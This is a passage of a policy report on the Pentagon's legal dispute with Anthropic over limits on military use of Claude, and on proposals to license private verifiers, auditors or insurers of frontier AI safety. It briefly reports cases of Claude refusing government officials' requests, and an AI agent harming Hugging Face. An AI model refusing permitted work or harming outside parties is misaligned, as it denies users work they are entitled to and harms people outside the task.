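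Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August, and the appeals court ruled against it by two votes to one on 25 September. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) sets out the appeals court's reasoning.

| | California | Washington, D.C. |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252 | Supply Chain Security Act |
| Who can pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Measures under review | The designation, the ban across federal agencies and the ban on contractors' dealings with Anthropic | Exclusion of Claude from the Pentagon's supply chain |
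| Could Anthropic tamper with Claude? | It could not alter a model in use, and the Pentagon tested every new one | It trained the model and could in theory supply altered updates, which was enough |
| Free speech claim | Accepted | Rejected |
| Result | Measures unlawful | Exclusion upheld |

The rulings conflict less than they seem to. A company that openly insists on its terms is hard to describe as an adversary planning sabotage, but the 2018 law doesn't require it to be one. Lin was also judging much broader measures, and the government conceded that no statute allowed Hegseth to bar contractors from all commercial activity with Anthropic.

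The judges disagreed about the evidence. Lin gave great weight to the Pentagon's testing of each model and found no articulable reason to expect sabotage. The appeals court's majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's view of the risk (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026). It cited, among other things, past cases in which Claude had refused officials' requests. One such case involved the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which had been using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic had worked with the government to fix the problem. The case shows that a supplier's settings can obstruct an agency's work, but it is weak evidence that the supplier is willing to commit sabotage.

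On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the majority had read a law meant for hostile foreign actors so broadly that it could apply to any government contractor (Reuters, cited in Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*). The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying the case raised no legal question of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed three major rulings that favored the executive since 2018.

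No decision on rehearing had appeared by early December 2026, so the narrower exclusion remained in force. Lin's ruling against the broader measures also still stood.

### Can the state compel an essential company to sell?

Hegseth never carried out his threat to use the Defense Production Act. That law, passed in 1950 during the Korean War, lets the president require companies to accept national defense orders and fill them before other work. In 2020 Trump invoked it to make General Motors produce ventilators.

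The law would probably have let the Pentagon put its order for Claude ahead of other customers' orders. It is much less clear that the Pentagon could also have removed the two limits. Commerce Department rules normally let a supplier turn down a priority order if the buyer will not meet its regular terms of sale, or if the supplier does not make the item. Anthropic could have argued that its usage policy was a regular term of sale, since every version of its military policy had included both limits. The government could have answered that the limits existed only in the written policy, so removing them would not have required Anthropic to build anything new. A judge would have had to decide whether a limit on use counts as a term of sale.

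The threat also undermined the government's case in California. Lin pointed out that invoking the Act would have meant treating Anthropic as essential to national security, yet Hegseth declared the company a danger to it days after the threat.

An American company does not lose its right to refuse the government just because its work is essential. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills to keep them running during the Korean War, because Congress had not authorized it. Ten years earlier, in *United States v. Bethlehem Steel Corp.*, the Court had made the government honor First World War shipbuilding contracts that gave the builder very large profits. It held that Congress, not judges, should deal with companies that exploited a war. When the government depends on a company, officials have a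 strong reason to ask it to take on new duties, but they need a statute or a contract to impose them.

A company can keep the legal right to refuse the government's terms and still find refusing too expensive. Anthropic told the court that the full set of measures could cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", many times the value of the contract. The estimate was Anthropic's own, but the government offered no evidence against it.

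### Who should decide how the military uses AI?

The administration held that the elected government should set the terms. Hegseth wrote that the fate of the armed forces belonged to the commander-in-chief and the American people, "not unelected tech executives". Writing for the America First Policy Institute, a pro-Trump think tank, Thayer (2026) argued more narrowly in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*. He accepted that a company may "criticize the government and decline its business", but objected to letting a supplier keep control over lawful uses of technology the military depends on. Voters can remove a president but have no say over Anthropic's chief executive, and a commander needs to know before an operation whether a tool will be available.

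This is a good argument for letting officials reject a supplier's terms, but they can do that by buying from someone else, and Lin's ruling left the Pentagon free to choose its AI vendors. Limiting the military to "lawful" uses also leaves much to the discretion of the officials being limited. For example, the requirement of human judgment over the use of force by autonomous weapons comes from a Pentagon directive, which the department can rewrite without asking Congress.

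Amodei argued that a supplier may set conditions and decline work. He agreed that the Pentagon, "not private companies, makes military decisions", and said Anthropic had never objected to particular operations. But he said some uses were beyond what the technology could do safely, and that he could not "in good conscience" agree to them. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

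A condition set by one of many suppliers has little effect on policy, but if only two or three companies can build a capable model and all of them set the same condition, they in effect make a national rule. A limit can also cause trouble once the military depends on the product. Michael complained that an Anthropic executive, talking to another contractor, had questioned the use of Claude in an operation. Before the designation, Anthropic assured the Pentagon that it had no objection, and Michael identified no attempt to stop the operation. Still, an officer who heard about the conversation might reasonably have worried about what would happen next time. The case for declining work is therefore strongest before the military has built its systems around a product.

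Others think Congress should set the rules for military AI, rather than Anthropic or the Pentagon. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor who filed a brief supporting Anthropic in Washington, made this argument in Lawfare. A statute would bind every supplier and every secretary of war, and legislators would have to defend it in public. Amodei's concern about surveillance is also a reason for legislation. Agencies can already buy Americans' location records from data brokers, and AI could combine such records into detailed profiles of millions of people. If that is a gap in the law, a company's usage policy can close it only for its own product.

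Congress may take years to act, however, and a president can veto what it passes. Until a law is in place, whichever party has more bargaining power sets the terms. A statute might also settle only part of the dispute. If Congress permitted a kind of autonomous weapon, a developer could still refuse to supply the model for it, and legislators would have to decide separately whether the company must sell it.

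### What other developers accepted

OpenAI announced its own Pentagon agreement within hours of the break with Anthropic. The parts OpenAI published allow the military to use its models for all lawful purposes. The agreement also addresses domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, but it limits weapons use only where law or Pentagon policy already requires human control. That limit could change if the policy did, whereas Anthropic's prohibitions did not depend on government policy.

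OpenAI also said the agreement included a "safety layer" of its own technical safeguards. Amodei, whose company competes with OpenAI, dismissed this as "safety theater" in a staff memo that later leaked. The comparison may be less favorable to Anthropic than he suggested, because a safeguard that makes a model refuse a request could stop a forbidden use, whereas Anthropic had no means of detecting one. How effective OpenAI's safeguards are depends on what they block and whether the Pentagon can have them removed.

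In July 2025, Google and xAI received agreements with the same maximum value as Anthropic's. While pressing Amodei for a concession, Hegseth told him that the Pentagon had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns, but his remark doesn't establish what each vendor's contract contained. A group of OpenAI and Google staff, acting in their personal capacities, filed a brief supporting Anthropic, so employees' views did not always match their companies' terms.

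### Who could hold up whom?

The Pentagon was vulnerable to pressure from Anthropic over terms because it and its contractors had built Claude into their systems. Its technology office allowed 180 days to remove Claude, which suggests officials did not expect to replace it quickly. The military also used Anthropic's models to support operations in the Iran war after the talks collapsed, according to a CNBC report cited in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

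But Anthropic could do little with that dependence in the short run, because a model already on military systems kept working even if the company objected. Its bargaining power came from being able to withhold the next model. Some parts of the government were seeking Anthropic's help while others were excluding it. According to news reports in the court record, the National Security Agency began using Mythos, Anthropic's restricted model, soon after the company announced it in April. By May, CAISI had also renegotiated its testing agreement with Anthropic.

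The contract gave the Pentagon little power over Anthropic. The company raised $81.3 billion when it went public in November, Adevărul reports, about 400 times the contract's maximum value. The government had far more power over Anthropic's other customers. More than a hundred business customers contacted the company with doubts about the designation, and one partner switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration.

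Unlike an ordinary customer, the Pentagon could tell thousands of other companies to cancel their orders with a developer too, because so many companies want defense contracts. This goes beyond the usual hold-up problem, in which a firm risks losing money it has already invested in one relationship. A developer that had invested nothing in military work would still be exposed if its customers sold to the Pentagon.

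Anthropic's successful share sale shows that the company survived its refusal, though Lin's injunction had protected it from the broadest measures since March. The narrower exclusion still hurt the company, and contractors that rely on Claude still face legal risk and disruption, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

### Obligation, bargaining or retaliation?

The evidence for a growing public obligation is weak. Hegseth's contract language was meant for every AI supplier, so it was a standard purchasing term, not a duty created by Anthropic's special role. When Anthropic refused, the government dropped it as a supplier instead of requiring it to serve. The closest thing to a public obligation was the order to keep supplying the Pentagon for up to six months, which resembles a duty of continuity. But Anthropic had already offered to help with a transition, and the order had no clear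 legal basis for enforcement.

Ordinary bargaining explains the first part of the dispute well. The Pentagon wanted fewer limits, Anthropic wanted to keep two, and each could walk away. Bargaining may also explain why the Pentagon excluded Claude from its supply chain. Michael told CNBC in November that the supply chain includes weapons developers, so a model they cannot use for weapons work is a risk to it. He said Anthropic's terms ruled out weapons development and battlefield management. Those restrictions are broader than the two limits in the court record, and he may have meant the stricter commercial terms that some contractors accept. A buyer could reasonably want its subcontractors to avoid a component with such terms, even if it trusted the component's maker.

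Bargaining is a much weaker explanation for the government's other actions. Trump's ban covered agencies with no part in national security, and Hegseth's order covered business with no connection to the military. Both announcements came before Michael wrote the four-page risk assessment meant to justify the designation. In it, he said the risk had grown because Anthropic was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Pentagon rules assigned the assessment to the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it while he was the official negotiating the contract.

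The government also gave inconsistent accounts of what Anthropic could have done to avoid the designation. Hegseth implied in his ultimatum that accepting the new terms would be enough. In court, government lawyers said the government feared that Anthropic might secretly alter a future model regardless of the contract. If that was the concern, accepting the new terms would not have removed the risk. Michael's "very close" email is also hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage, though it fits an attempt to use the designation as leverage.

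Retaliation is therefore the best explanation for the government-wide ban and the order to contractors, while bargaining and security could plausibly explain the narrower exclusion. When the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation (*Order*, 2026), it rejected the retaliation claim and attributed the designation to Anthropic's refusal to authorize the two uses. But Anthropic refused and criticized the government in the same week, so it is difficult to tell how far the government was responding to the refusal and how far to the criticism.

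A second refusal would help to separate the effect of Anthropic's refusal from that of its public criticism. If another developer turned down the same terms without criticizing the Pentagon publicly, and the Pentagon just let its contract end, that would suggest that Anthropic's criticism made the difference. If that developer received the same designation, the refusal itself would look more important. Messages among officials from before 24 February could show whether anyone had worried about sabotage before the dispute became public. If Anthropic accepted the Pentagon's terms and officials then lifted the designation without any change to Claude, that would suggest they had used it mainly as leverage. Evidence of a public obligation would be a law or court order requiring a developer to keep supplying the military on terms it had refused, because the military could not do without that developer.

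## Should governments license private organizations to verify AI safety?

The Pentagon and Anthropic fought over terms that no statute had settled. Legislators in several American states and in Congress want to settle in advance who should check an AI developer's safety claims and what the checker owes the public. They most often discuss the *independent verification organization* (IVO), a private body that a government licenses to certify that a developer meets safety goals.

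### How the model works

In its full form, the model has five steps:

1. The government sets an outcome, such as keeping the chance that a model helps someone build a biological weapon below some level. It does not say how to test for this.
2. Private organizations apply for licenses, and each submits a plan for measuring the risk. The government licenses those whose plans look adequate.
3. A developer chooses one of the licensed verifiers and pays it.
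4. The verifier examines the developer's models and safety practices, and certifies them if they meet the outcome.
5. Certification brings the developer a legal benefit, such as protection from some lawsuits.

The government then has to supervise only the verifiers, and it can revoke the license of one that approves unsafe models.

The idea dates from a 2019 paper by Jack Clark, then at OpenAI and later a co-founder of Anthropic, and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield. They called it "regulatory markets" and published a fuller version in 2023. Under their plan, the law would require developers to buy oversight from a licensed private regulator.

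In 2025, the policy analyst Dean Ball proposed a voluntary version of the IVO model. Developers that opted in would be protected from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their AI systems. The nonprofit Fathom turned the proposal into model legislation, according to the law professor Gabriel Weil in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (2026). Fathom promotes the IVO model, and Ball was a fellow there. He now works at OpenAI, according to *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on which he advised.

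A voluntary scheme has to offer developers a reward that is worth the cost of the audit and the risk of a bad result, while a compulsory scheme needs no reward. The more valuable the reward is, the more harm an undeserved certificate can do.

### What California and Illinois enacted

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The Carnegie report describes this approach as trusting companies to design their own safeguards and disclose the evidence, while giving officials the power to check their claims. The report concludes that California still needs to strengthen its system for evaluating models. On 9 September 2026, the governor signed two laws about the people who would do these evaluations.

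The first, SB 813, lost most of its legal benefit in the legislature. Earlier versions, recorded in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), would have had the attorney general designate verifiers for renewable three-year terms. If someone sued a certified developer over an injury, the court would have presumed that the developer took reasonable care unless the injured person showed otherwise. The final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), has neither provision. Developers have little legal reason to hire a verifier, because this version does not require it and makes an audit under the state's standards "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit.

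SB 813 gives a state agency until January 2028 to write criteria for designating verifiers and procedures for suspending them. Grounds for suspension must include conflicts of interest, false statements, poor documentation and cybersecurity lapses. A verifier may charge the developer market rates, but the fee cannot depend on the result. Each year the verifier must report to the agency and the legislature on its methods and on changes to its funding or governance, but it need not report what it found.

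The second law, AB 1405, covers every audit that a company needs to comply with state law, not only audits of the most advanced models. From January 2029, nobody may sell such an audit without registering. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) shows that to register, an auditor mainly has to describe its methods and qualifications and pay a fee, without passing a test of skill. Registered auditors must keep their records for ten years and may not audit their own work. An earlier version of the law barred auditors from taking a job with a client for 12 months after an audit, but lawmakers weakened this safeguard, and the final law bars it only during the audit.

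Illinois went further than California in July 2026 by requiring audits. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), developers of the most advanced models must hire an independent auditor every year from 2028 if their annual revenue exceeds $500 million. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the California and New York laws on advanced AI have no such requirement.

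The Illinois auditor has a right to see unredacted documents, although the developer can require it to read them on site without taking notes. The auditor reports on whether the developer has complied with the Act's rules, including the duty to follow its own safety framework, so a developer with a weak framework could pass. The developer must publish a redacted copy of the report within 30 days, and the Act gives state officials a right only to a redacted version.

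The Act also has the kind of gaps that contract theory predicts. It forbids the developer and the auditor to hold a "financial interest" in each other but does not define the term. A court might have to decide whether a joint business group like the one between Accenture and Anthropic counts as one.

### The federal proposal

Representative Jay Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) showed it pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee in September. The bill will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current session ends in early January 2027.

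The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House of Representatives bill, combines a compulsory audit with review by a licensed verifier, or IVO. Large developers would have to hire an auditor each year to check that they follow their own frameworks. Those with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending over three years would also have to retain an IVO to judge whether their frameworks are good enough. At least every six months, the IVO would send a report to the Commerce Department and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not keep bad news from officials.

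The bill's standard would give verifiers a lot of power. Safeguards are acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, which the bill defines as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or doing over $1 billion in damage. Technical tests can help estimate that risk, but they cannot show how much economic benefit would justify it. Elected officials usually answer for such judgments. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the bill and formerly employed Ball, says Commerce would intervene only when a model presents an imminent catastrophic risk.

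| | California SB 813 | California AB 1405 | Illinois SB 315 | FRONTIER Act (bill) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Must developers use it? | No | Only if another state law requires an audit | Yes, if large | Yes, if very large |
| License | Optional designation based on expertise | Compulsory registration | None, but the auditor must show competence | Compulsory, based on a plan |
| Independence | Freedom from the client's control | No ties that would impair judgment | No financial interest on either side | Independence from the AI industry |
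| Records and reports | Yearly report on methods and funding | Report to the client; records kept ten years | Developer publishes a redacted report | Report to Commerce every six months or sooner |
| Liability | No rule for verifiers | Referral to the attorney general | Fines on the developer of up to $1 million, then $3 million | Broad immunity for verifiers, according to PolicyRisk |
| Loss of license | Agency to write the procedure | Removal after notice and a chance to fix or contest the problem | No license to lose | Commerce must revoke for listed failings |

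The entry on immunity comes from *HR9925*, PolicyRisk's summary of the bill. According to the summary, a narrow right to sue under federal law would remain. Broad immunity would make it easier to recruit good verifiers, but it would also exempt them from one of the duties that Congress gave credit-rating agencies after the 2008 crisis.

### Speed, expertise and competition

Supporters argue that private verifiers can keep up with AI better than a statute can. Andrew Freedman, the chief executive of Fathom, says that writing perfect rules and "freezing them in place won't work". The Carnegie report describes the risk of entrenching bad policy by acting too early, or leaving people exposed to serious harm by acting too late. Under the IVO model, a verifier could replace an outdated test without waiting for a new law. The FRONTIER Act would require Commerce to revoke the license of a verifier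 whose methods had become obsolete.

This is a good argument about changing the tests, but the system itself might still be slow to start. California's agency has until 2028 just to write its criteria. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes that Illinois gave auditors roughly a year and a half to build the expertise its law requires.

The argument from expertise is stronger. Private evaluators already employ people who know how to test advanced models, and CAISI could not replace them all on its $10 million budget. The argument from competition is the weakest of the three, because inspectors have often become more lenient when the companies they inspected could choose among them. Supporters need a reason to think AI verifiers would compete on accuracy.

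### Would developers hire lenient referees?

Weil objected in July 2026 that verifiers that depend on repeat business would have an incentive to grade leniently, and that developers could shop for a lenient one. He thinks shielding certified developers from liability would make this worse, because they would work to earn the certificate instead of looking for every affordable way to reduce harm. He also doubts that licensing can solve the problem, because a government able to second-guess verifiers' technical judgments would have much less need to outsource the work.

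Supporters of private certification often cite UL, but Weil thinks its history supports his position. The fire insurers that backed UL in its early decades lost money when it made mistakes. Manufacturers now pay for its tests, but their customers still want safe products because the customers bear the risk. An AI agent may instead harm a company that never bought it, as happened to Hugging Face.

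California's final law omits the shield that Weil criticized, so that part of his objection now applies mainly to other states. Connecticut, for example, has created a pilot program with up to five IVOs, whose certificates would help a developer in court but not fully protect it.

The threat of losing a license is the best reply to the rest of his objection. Suppose a verifier makes $4 million a year from each client and expects to keep a client for five years. If a strict report will drive one client to a rival, the verifier loses $20 million by writing it. A lenient report keeps the client, but if the government finds out and revokes the license, the verifier loses $20 million for *every* client it has. Strictness therefore pays only if the chance of losing the license after a lenient report is above 1/*n*, where *n* is the number of clients. That threshold is 50 percent for a verifier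 with two clients and 10 percent for one with ten.

Officials could raise that chance by rechecking some of the verifiers' work. In Gujarat, engineers rechecked only a fifth of the auditors' readings. But AI verification may be harder to recheck than a chimney reading, which a second engineer can take again, because two competent teams may disagree about whether a model is safe enough.

The FRONTIER Act would hold verifiers more directly responsible for results. A verifier would lose its license if a model it had verified turned out to lack adequate safeguards, unless the verifier had identified the weakness and recommended a fix that the developer ignored. This exception would reward candid warnings, but it would also give verifiers a reason to protect themselves by listing every conceivable weakness, which could make the important ones harder to notice.

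### Insurers in place of verifiers

Weil proposes instead that AI developers be required to carry liability insurance. The government would set the minimum coverage and check that insurers could pay claims. Insurers would assess the risk themselves or hire evaluators, and they could require safety improvements as a condition of coverage. An insurer that underestimated the risk would pay more in claims than it had planned for. Policies would cover a developer's whole operation and typically last a year. A major change, such as a new training run, would prompt a new assessment.

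AI disasters are hard to insure because nobody has good data on them. Weil answers that insurers covered satellites, cyberattacks and nuclear reactors before they had much loss history. But nuclear coverage relied heavily on the government. When the Price-Anderson Act set up the American system in 1957, private insurers offered $60 million of coverage per reactor, and the government promised up to $500 million more.

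Weil accepts that insurance works poorly for the largest risks. Suppose an insurer has $2 billion to pay claims, and a developer has a 1-in-50 chance each year of causing a $500 million accident. The insurer expects to pay $10 million a year, so its premium will cover the full expected harm. If the developer also has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of causing a $100 billion catastrophe, that adds $100 million a year in expected harm. But the insurer can lose only its $2 billion, so it expects to pay just $2 million a year for the catastrophe, and its premium would cover only a fiftieth of that added harm.

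For such cases, he suggests that every leading developer could owe a share of the damages if one of them caused a catastrophe, as nuclear reactor owners now do. Courts could also award punitive damages after near misses, and insurers would have to disclose their risk assessments and face liability for false ones. He also argues that stronger containment and monitoring reduce both small and large risks, so a premium based on ordinary accidents would still prevent some catastrophes.

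Another weakness of his proposal is that an insurer pays only when a victim can prove who caused the harm. An insurer would have paid nothing to the organizations that never noticed the AI intrusions of 2026. Mandatory insurance will therefore undercount the harm unless it comes with a duty to tell victims what happened.

Insurers could also gradually take on a public role. Once states required drivers to carry insurance, a driver whom every insurer refused could not legally drive, so states created plans that require insurers to share these drivers. An AI developer that could not buy required coverage would likewise complain that insurers were keeping it from operating. Weil would welcome a premium that forced a company to abandon a dangerous project, but officials might not if the company also supplied the military.

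### Auditing standards, pooled funds and government auditors

In January 2026, Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, and his co-authors published *Frontier AI Auditing*, which is mainly about what a good audit should involve, not who should license the auditor. It proposes four levels of assurance, ranging from time-limited examinations of particular systems to continuous checks of the company that should work even if it tries to deceive the auditors. An agency could write these levels into an IVO license, which would make it harder to pass off a weak audit as a thorough one. But the higher levels would also make an auditor harder to replace, because a newcomer would need months to learn what the existing auditor knew.

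Under pooled funding, developers pay into a common fund according to a fixed formula, and an independent body, rather than the developer, pays the evaluators. A small voluntary version began in 2023, when Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropies put more than $10 million into an AI Safety Fund for research, including research on testing. A voluntary fund depends on its donors' goodwill, so a law would have to make the payments compulsory. It would also have to take the choice of evaluator away from the developer, as the Gujarat reform did. The independent body would then become the obvious target for lobbying.

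The case for government auditors is strongest where a test requires classified information. An evaluator needs such information to judge properly whether a model helps people design nuclear weapons. Stein and colleagues compared auditing systems and recommend that public bodies take a direct part in safety tests that need deep access to a model. They would leave audits of company governance and security, and tests that need no inside access, mostly to supervised private firms. They estimate that a jurisdiction as large as the United States might need hundreds of public staff. CAISI's whole budget would pay for 40 staff at $250,000 each.

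A publicly owned verifier can still lack independence or openness, as the dismissal of CAISI's director and the agency's unpublished reports show. But a developer usually has stronger legal grounds for challenging a decision by an official than one by a private verifier.

### Duties at the start and duties left to grow

None of the private designs settles all five kinds of public obligation in advance.

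| Design | Duties from the start | Duties most likely to grow later |
|---|---|---|
| California's IVOs | Disclosure of methods and funding | Disclosure of findings |
| Illinois's auditors | A full report to the developer, which must publish a redacted copy | Continuity, serving every developer, warning officials directly |
| FRONTIER Act's IVOs | Regular disclosure to Commerce | Continuity, serving every developer, priority in an emergency |
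| Mandatory insurance | Disclosure of risk assessments, in Weil's version | Covering developers that nobody wants to insure |
| Brundage's audits | Whatever the contract or license says | Continuity, especially at the deeper levels |
| Pooled funding with assigned evaluators | Even-handed treatment, because evaluators do not pick their clients | Continuity, investigation of accidents |
| Government auditors | Fair procedure and public-records law | Disclosure of findings that officials want to keep secret |

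Legislators have the least reason to impose new duties on California's verifiers, because developers don't have to use them. They would have more reason to do so in Illinois and under the FRONTIER Act, where a developer that couldn't find a willing auditor would be breaking the law through no fault of its own. That developer would have the same complaint as a farmer shut out of the Chicago grain warehouses, and legislators would probably respond by requiring auditors to accept all qualified clients.

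AB 1405 gives auditors more procedural protection than it gives developers. An auditor gets notice and a chance to respond before the state removes it, but a developer has no similar right before the auditor signs a critical report. The FRONTIER Act would protect developers better. According to PolicyRisk, a developer would have 14 days to respond to an assessment, and the verifier would then have seven days to give its opinion on the response.

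### Could a verifier become too important to lose?

A shortage of verifiers seems likely at first. The FRONTIER Act would give very large developers one year to hire a verifier after Commerce licensed the first one with room for a client, so licensing a single small verifier could set the deadline for all of them. Requiring verifiers to be independent of the AI industry would limit the supply further, because many people who understand advanced models have worked for the companies that build them.

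Registration costs could also keep small groups out. The California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025) reports an estimate of $5 million to $10 million a year to run an earlier version of the state's registry. If 20 auditors split $5 million, each would pay $250,000 a year. But the law covers many kinds of AI, so 200 auditors could register, and each would then pay only $25,000. The state may also charge auditors less than the full cost.

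In a small market, it is hard to make the threat of revoking a verifier's license both strong and credible. Suppose there are six very large developers. If three verifiers have two clients each, a verifier gains from being strict only when the chance of revocation is above 50 percent. If one verifier has all six clients, it has more to lose and would be strict at any chance above 17 percent. But revoking its license would leave every developer without a verifier, so the verifier may reasonably expect the government not to follow through.

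When only a few firms can do the verification, a government may be reluctant to prosecute one of them. Financial auditing has already had this problem. Arthur Andersen stopped auditing public companies in 2002 after its conviction in the Enron case, leaving four large accounting firms. In 2005, KPMG, one of the four, admitted selling fraudulent tax shelters. The Justice Department agreed not to put the firm on trial if it paid $456 million and accepted an outside monitor, amid concern that another collapse would leave large companies with too few auditors.

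The FRONTIER Act would require the Commerce Department to revoke a verifier's license after making certain findings. If only one verifier existed, officials would have a strong reason not to make those findings, so the requirement might be little tougher than letting them choose whether to revoke. They would be freer to make the findings if a government team could take over the tests, or if a pooled fund paid a second verifier to stay ready.

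## Which arrangements limit or encourage the growth of public duties?

A government depends less on one verifier if it pays a second to stay ready. It can reduce its dependence on a private firm in several other ways, and most of them also affect how many public duties the firm acquires. Whether that effect is an advantage depends on whether private firms should have more public duties.

### Should private firms owe more?

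*Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, an opinion article published by Common Dreams in October 2026, argues that Congress should require licenses and independent tests, and let officials halt a dangerous model, before AI developers sell shares to the public. It describes limited liability, the rule that shareholders can lose only what they invested, as a privilege the state grants on the assumption that a company can compensate the people it harms. The article argues that no company could pay for a catastrophe. Anthropic was preparing its own share sale when the article was published.

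People who want to limit public duties worry that an evaluator with many duties to a government may lose the independence that made its judgments useful. They also worry that expensive duties can keep small competitors out of the market, and that voters may not know whom to blame when a private firm does an official's job badly. *America Doesn’t Need a New East India Company* (2026), from the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that a government should set rules for everyone and not involve itself in how particular firms fare.

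Common Dreams wants Congress to debate the duties and apply them to every developer, and the Competitive Enterprise Institute also prefers general laws. Neither article defends duties that accumulate on one firm without anyone deciding to impose them. One can also consistently want developers to owe more and evaluators less, because developers create the risk and have far more money.

### Fixed terms and rival suppliers

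A fixed term followed by open bidding stops a firm's role from becoming permanent by default. Officials must list the duties they want each time they invite bids, so an informal habit, such as briefing officials early, either lapses or becomes a written duty that the winner can price. This limits unplanned duties but can increase planned ones, because officials can ask for more in each new contract, as Parliament could whenever the Bank of England's charter came up for renewal.

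The best evidence on rebidding comes from federally funded research and development centers, which private organizations run for federal agencies. From fiscal year 1998 to 2009, Congress required the Department of Energy to open its laboratory contracts to competition unless the energy secretary granted a waiver. Gallo (2026), in *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)*, reports that a competition took about 18 months of staff time and cost each bidder $3 million to $5 million. The department found that the new contractors had mostly performed no better overall than the old ones.

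The department had a reason to play down the benefits of these competitions because it had to run them. A commission concluded in 2003 that competition disciplines contractors in a way that oversight alone cannot. But changing contractors does not always bring in new managers. When the department replaced the operator of Los Alamos National Laboratory in 2018 over health and safety problems, the winning group included the University of California, which had already helped to run the laboratory.

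Rebidding would be harder to afford in AI testing. A $5 million bid is a small expense for the operator of Los Alamos, which spent $3.9 billion of federal research money in fiscal year 2024, but it would equal a full year's income for an evaluator whose contract pays $5 million a year. Short contracts also discourage investment. The evaluator in the earlier hold-up example spent $6 million on its tests and earned $5 million a year, so it needed more than 14 months to break even and would not have built the tests for a one-year contract.

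Hiring several suppliers also limits new duties. If two evaluators can run the same test, officials have less reason to demand that either one stay in business or serve every developer. The disadvantage is that both evaluators must build the tests. Suppose each builds the $6 million tests and they share the payments equally for two years. Each receives $5 million, so neither will start unless the government pays each at least $1 million more. The second set of tests also reduces the total gain over the two years from $14 million to $8 million. The government would have to assign the work itself, because developers might otherwise choose the more lenient evaluator.

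Switching can be slow even when other suppliers are available. The Pentagon had agreements with Anthropic's competitors but still allowed months to remove Claude. In testing, confidentiality is a further obstacle, because a developer may trust only one outsider with its data. In March 2026 CAISI and the nonprofit OpenMined began developing ways to evaluate AI systems without exposing confidential data, according to ExecutiveGov. If these methods work, developers will have a weaker excuse for excluding a second evaluator.

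### Public expertise, open records and takeover rights

Officials who can run tests themselves can judge the quality of an evaluator's work and take over part of it if the evaluator leaves. They are therefore less likely to burden the evaluator with duties out of fear of losing it, and better able to specify the duties they want. The 737 MAX case showed the danger of having too few such officials at the FAA.

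Pay is the main cost of public expertise. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* says that new PhDs who join AI companies often receive twice the maximum pay for most government workers, and that senior researchers receive at least five times as much. Federal hiring rules also slow recruitment.

Disclosure rules usually encourage public duties to grow. Once a private evaluator publishes its findings, journalists, lawmakers and customers start to rely on them and notice when a finding is late or missing. But if CAISI had a duty to publish its reports, private evaluators would face less pressure to inform the public. Disclosure can also reveal how to misuse a model, and a developer that expects embarrassing publicity may withdraw from voluntary testing.

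A takeover right lets the state run a service when the private provider fails. In Britain, a state-owned operator takes over when a train company can no longer meet its contract. This happened on the East Coast main line in 2009 and 2018, after private operators had promised the government more money than they could earn from the line. The trains kept running both times. Because the state has a fallback, it has less need to make a firm continue at a loss. But firms that know the state will step in may make reckless bids.

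A government would find it harder to take over an evaluator than a railway, because the evaluator's skilled staff could resign. A right to take over the evaluator would work only if the evaluator regularly deposited usable copies of its tests and records, and government staff practiced running the tests.

### The federal research center as a middle form

A federally funded research and development center (FFRDC) is designed to combine several of these arrangements. An agency funds the center and sets its mission, while a university, nonprofit or company runs it and hires staff without most federal limits on pay. The first centers grew out of wartime research such as the atomic bomb project. Gallo counts 41 centers with 12 sponsoring agencies, and their share of federally funded research rose from 5 percent in 1953 to 17 percent in 2024. They spent $31.3 billion in federal money on research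 in fiscal year 2025, according to the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics.

Under federal procurement rules, a center gets unusual access to the government's data, staff and facilities. In return, *35.017 Federally Funded Research and Development Centers* requires it to act in the public interest, stay independent, avoid conflicts of interest and disclose its affairs fully to its sponsoring agency, but does not require it to disclose them to the public.

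The center and its sponsor must also have a written sponsoring agreement. Under *35.017-1 Sponsoring agreements*, the agreement or the agency's own policies must cover:

- the center's purpose and mission;
- how the relationship ends, and who owns the assets and pays the debts when it does;
- what happens to any earnings the center keeps;
- a ban on competing with private firms for other federal contracts, which need not apply to the center's parent organization;
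- whether the center may work for anyone else, and under what procedure.

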